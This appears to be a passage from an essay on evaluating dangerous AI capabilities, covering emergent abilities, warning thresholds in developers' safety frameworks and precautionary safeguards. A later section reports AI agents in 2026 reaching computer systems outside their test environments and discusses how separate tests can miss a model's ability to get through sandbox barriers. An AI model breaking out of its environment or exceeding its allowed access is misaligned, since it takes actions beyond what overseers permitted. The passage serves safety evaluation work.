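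Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. They accepted that strict scoring can hide gradual gains, but called this an incomplete explanation because abrupt rises also occurred on tasks that only required choosing an answer. On six tasks, they also found that larger models gave more probability to the correct answer even while their scores were still near chance. This was an early sign of improvement, but they could not use it to predict the size at which scores would rise.

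Later work leaves the dispute partly open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that gradual scoring smooths some of the jumps but not others. For instance, models trained in the same way from different random starting points can fall into two separate groups instead of spreading evenly around an average. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that researchers can predict a model's average error on text from its size and training much better than they can predict the specific abilities on which safety decisions usually depend.

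### False comfort and false alarm

A model's failure on an easy task is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, though people often find it reassuring. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous hacking ability, and that 50% of those models fail the car-wash question, compared with 60% of harmless models. A model that fails the question would still have about an 8.5% chance of being dangerous. Failure at a step that an attack requires is much better evidence.

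Even a relevant failure may disappear in a later model. Wei and colleagues describe a test called Word in Context, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be responsible and proposed training a different kind of model. Later, Google's much larger PaLM did better than chance without any major change of design, so the limit was GPT-3's size rather than the whole approach.

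Poor test conditions can have the same effect, as GPT-6 Astra's different results in the two harnesses showed. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get the model to do well.

False alarms are more likely when a test covers only part of a task. o3's score on the written virology test did not clearly carry over to the novices' laboratory work, but the score was not simply a false alarm. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. Writing a feasible plan is closer to laboratory work than answering a test question is, but it is still only one part of the work.

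Forecasters seem unsure how much weight to give each kind of evidence. In the study of biological risk, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the written test. Parry and colleagues asked a different group to imagine that a future laboratory trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. That group's median estimate of a large outbreak rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

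The written test therefore changed forecasts more than success in a laboratory did, although the laboratory result is much closer to the danger. The groups and the exact questions differed, which could explain some of this. The second group had also just learned that they had overestimated the benefits of AI in the first trial.

The experts in the first study thought the annual risk would reach 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought it would fall back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Because these measures could reduce the risk but take time to arrange, the written test could be worth acting on even though it exaggerates what novices can do.

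### Margins and precaution in safety rules

Developers' safety rules account for the risk of late warnings by setting the alarm below the dangerous level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that uses Critical Capability Levels, Google DeepMind's term for levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The framework provides for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which is meant to trigger an alarm if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

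The necessary margin depends on the pace of progress. If an ability doubles every eight months and developers test for it every six months, the warning threshold has to be set at 59% of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every 4.7 months, the threshold has to be 41%. If a developer kept the 59% threshold after the pace had changed, a model could score just below it on one test and reach the dangerous level three and a half months later, well before the next test.

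Testing only when a new model is released would widen the gap. AISI's best results in May came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, not a new model, and AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can significantly change its estimates.

Another approach is to assume that a model has a dangerous ability unless tests rule it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all warned in 2025 that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities in some of their models. It adds that established methods can't provide high confidence about a model's worst-case risks. A developer that waited for proof of danger would therefore often act too late.

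The case for precaution depends on how the burden of safeguards compares with the harm they prevent. If the harm from releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards is 20 times the burden of adding them, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. A developer following this rule would usually add safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, but would still have made the right choice each time.

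But if a company can't rule out danger in any of its new models, outsiders can't use the designation to tell which one is dangerous. It would help if companies also published what their tests found and how far the results were from the threshold. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level included examples of such findings, so it was more informative than the warning in August.

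Warning signs can also fail because of how people respond to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may misunderstand accurate test results or override them because of other priorities. The assessment of the framework with early warning evaluations gave it half marks for monitoring risk, partly because the framework tracked only abilities. The assessment gave it zero for having people who could challenge management's decisions about risk, because the framework mentioned none.

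*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends using indicators to organize continuing assessment, rather than committing in advance to a response when any one of them is reached. It argues that AI has already passed many thresholds, such as professional examinations, that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. This approach avoids overreacting to a test that turns out to measure something trivial. But it also makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to dismiss each warning as an exception. A fixed rule to pause and investigate, with the final response left open, would keep some of the advantages of both approaches.

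### Agents that reached outside systems

More than once in 2026, AI agents reached computer systems outside their test environments. Earlier tests had indicated some parts of these events but not others.

After AISI's results in April and May, a model's ability to break into a network was no surprise. But AISI had given the models a target to attack. Its tests did not measure whether an agent would attack something else while pursuing its task, or whether the test's barriers would stop it.

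The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes between a system's capabilities and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. It says that methods for assessing both are immature and that developers often discover unexpected ones only after deployment. The incidents fit that description. Ability tests had indicated that such an event was more likely, but not when it would happen or what would set it off.

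*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a more general reason for such gaps. Evaluators may assess components separately when the danger comes from combining them, and an assessment made under restricted access may not apply once a system has more powerful tools. For example, a hacking test and a separate check of the barriers could both give acceptable results, even though a model with that hacking ability could get through those barriers.

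Evaluators could test the combination by placing a small test environment inside a larger sealed one. The larger environment would contain imitations of outside systems, and evaluators would count how often agents tried to reach them without being told to. The agents must not be able to tell the imitations from real systems, which becomes harder to arrange as models improve.

An incident is also a warning sign, and unlike a test score, it leaves little doubt that the system has the dangerous ability. The warning comes too late to prevent the damage from that incident but may come early enough to prevent something worse. The absence of incidents is much less informative. It may mean that models are safe, that few of them have had the opportunity to cause harm, or that companies have not noticed or disclosed what happened.

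### Choosing tests when the cause is uncertain

The best choice of tests also depends on why abilities are uneven. If the retrieval account is right, dangerous abilities should depend on what is in the training data. Evaluators would learn most from pairs of tasks that human experts find equally hard, such as one involving a published software flaw and one involving an unpublished flaw. A high score on only the published flaws would be evidence that the model could carry out known attacks on unrepaired systems, but not new kinds of attack. Examining the training data would give an even earlier warning, because developers choose the data before the model exists.

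If the general-reasoning account is right, progress in one field should predict progress in others. Evaluators could then rely more on a general index and test each dangerous field less often. GPT-5.5 is a reason for caution, since it had unusually strong cyber results despite an ordinary index score. A defender of the account could reply that general ability had passed the level that hacking requires, so a small general gain produced a large gain in hacking. To support this, the defender would have to say in advance what index score biology or AI research requires.

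On the mixed view, a model may retrieve memorized answers in one field and reason in another, so evaluators need separate tests for each field, with both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If Karpathy is right about training, they should also watch where developers build exercises that a program can grade. A large new collection of automatically graded problems in laboratory planning would be reason to test for biological uplift sooner, even if no score had changed. People outside the companies rarely learn about such collections, so governments could use this sign only if developers had to disclose them.
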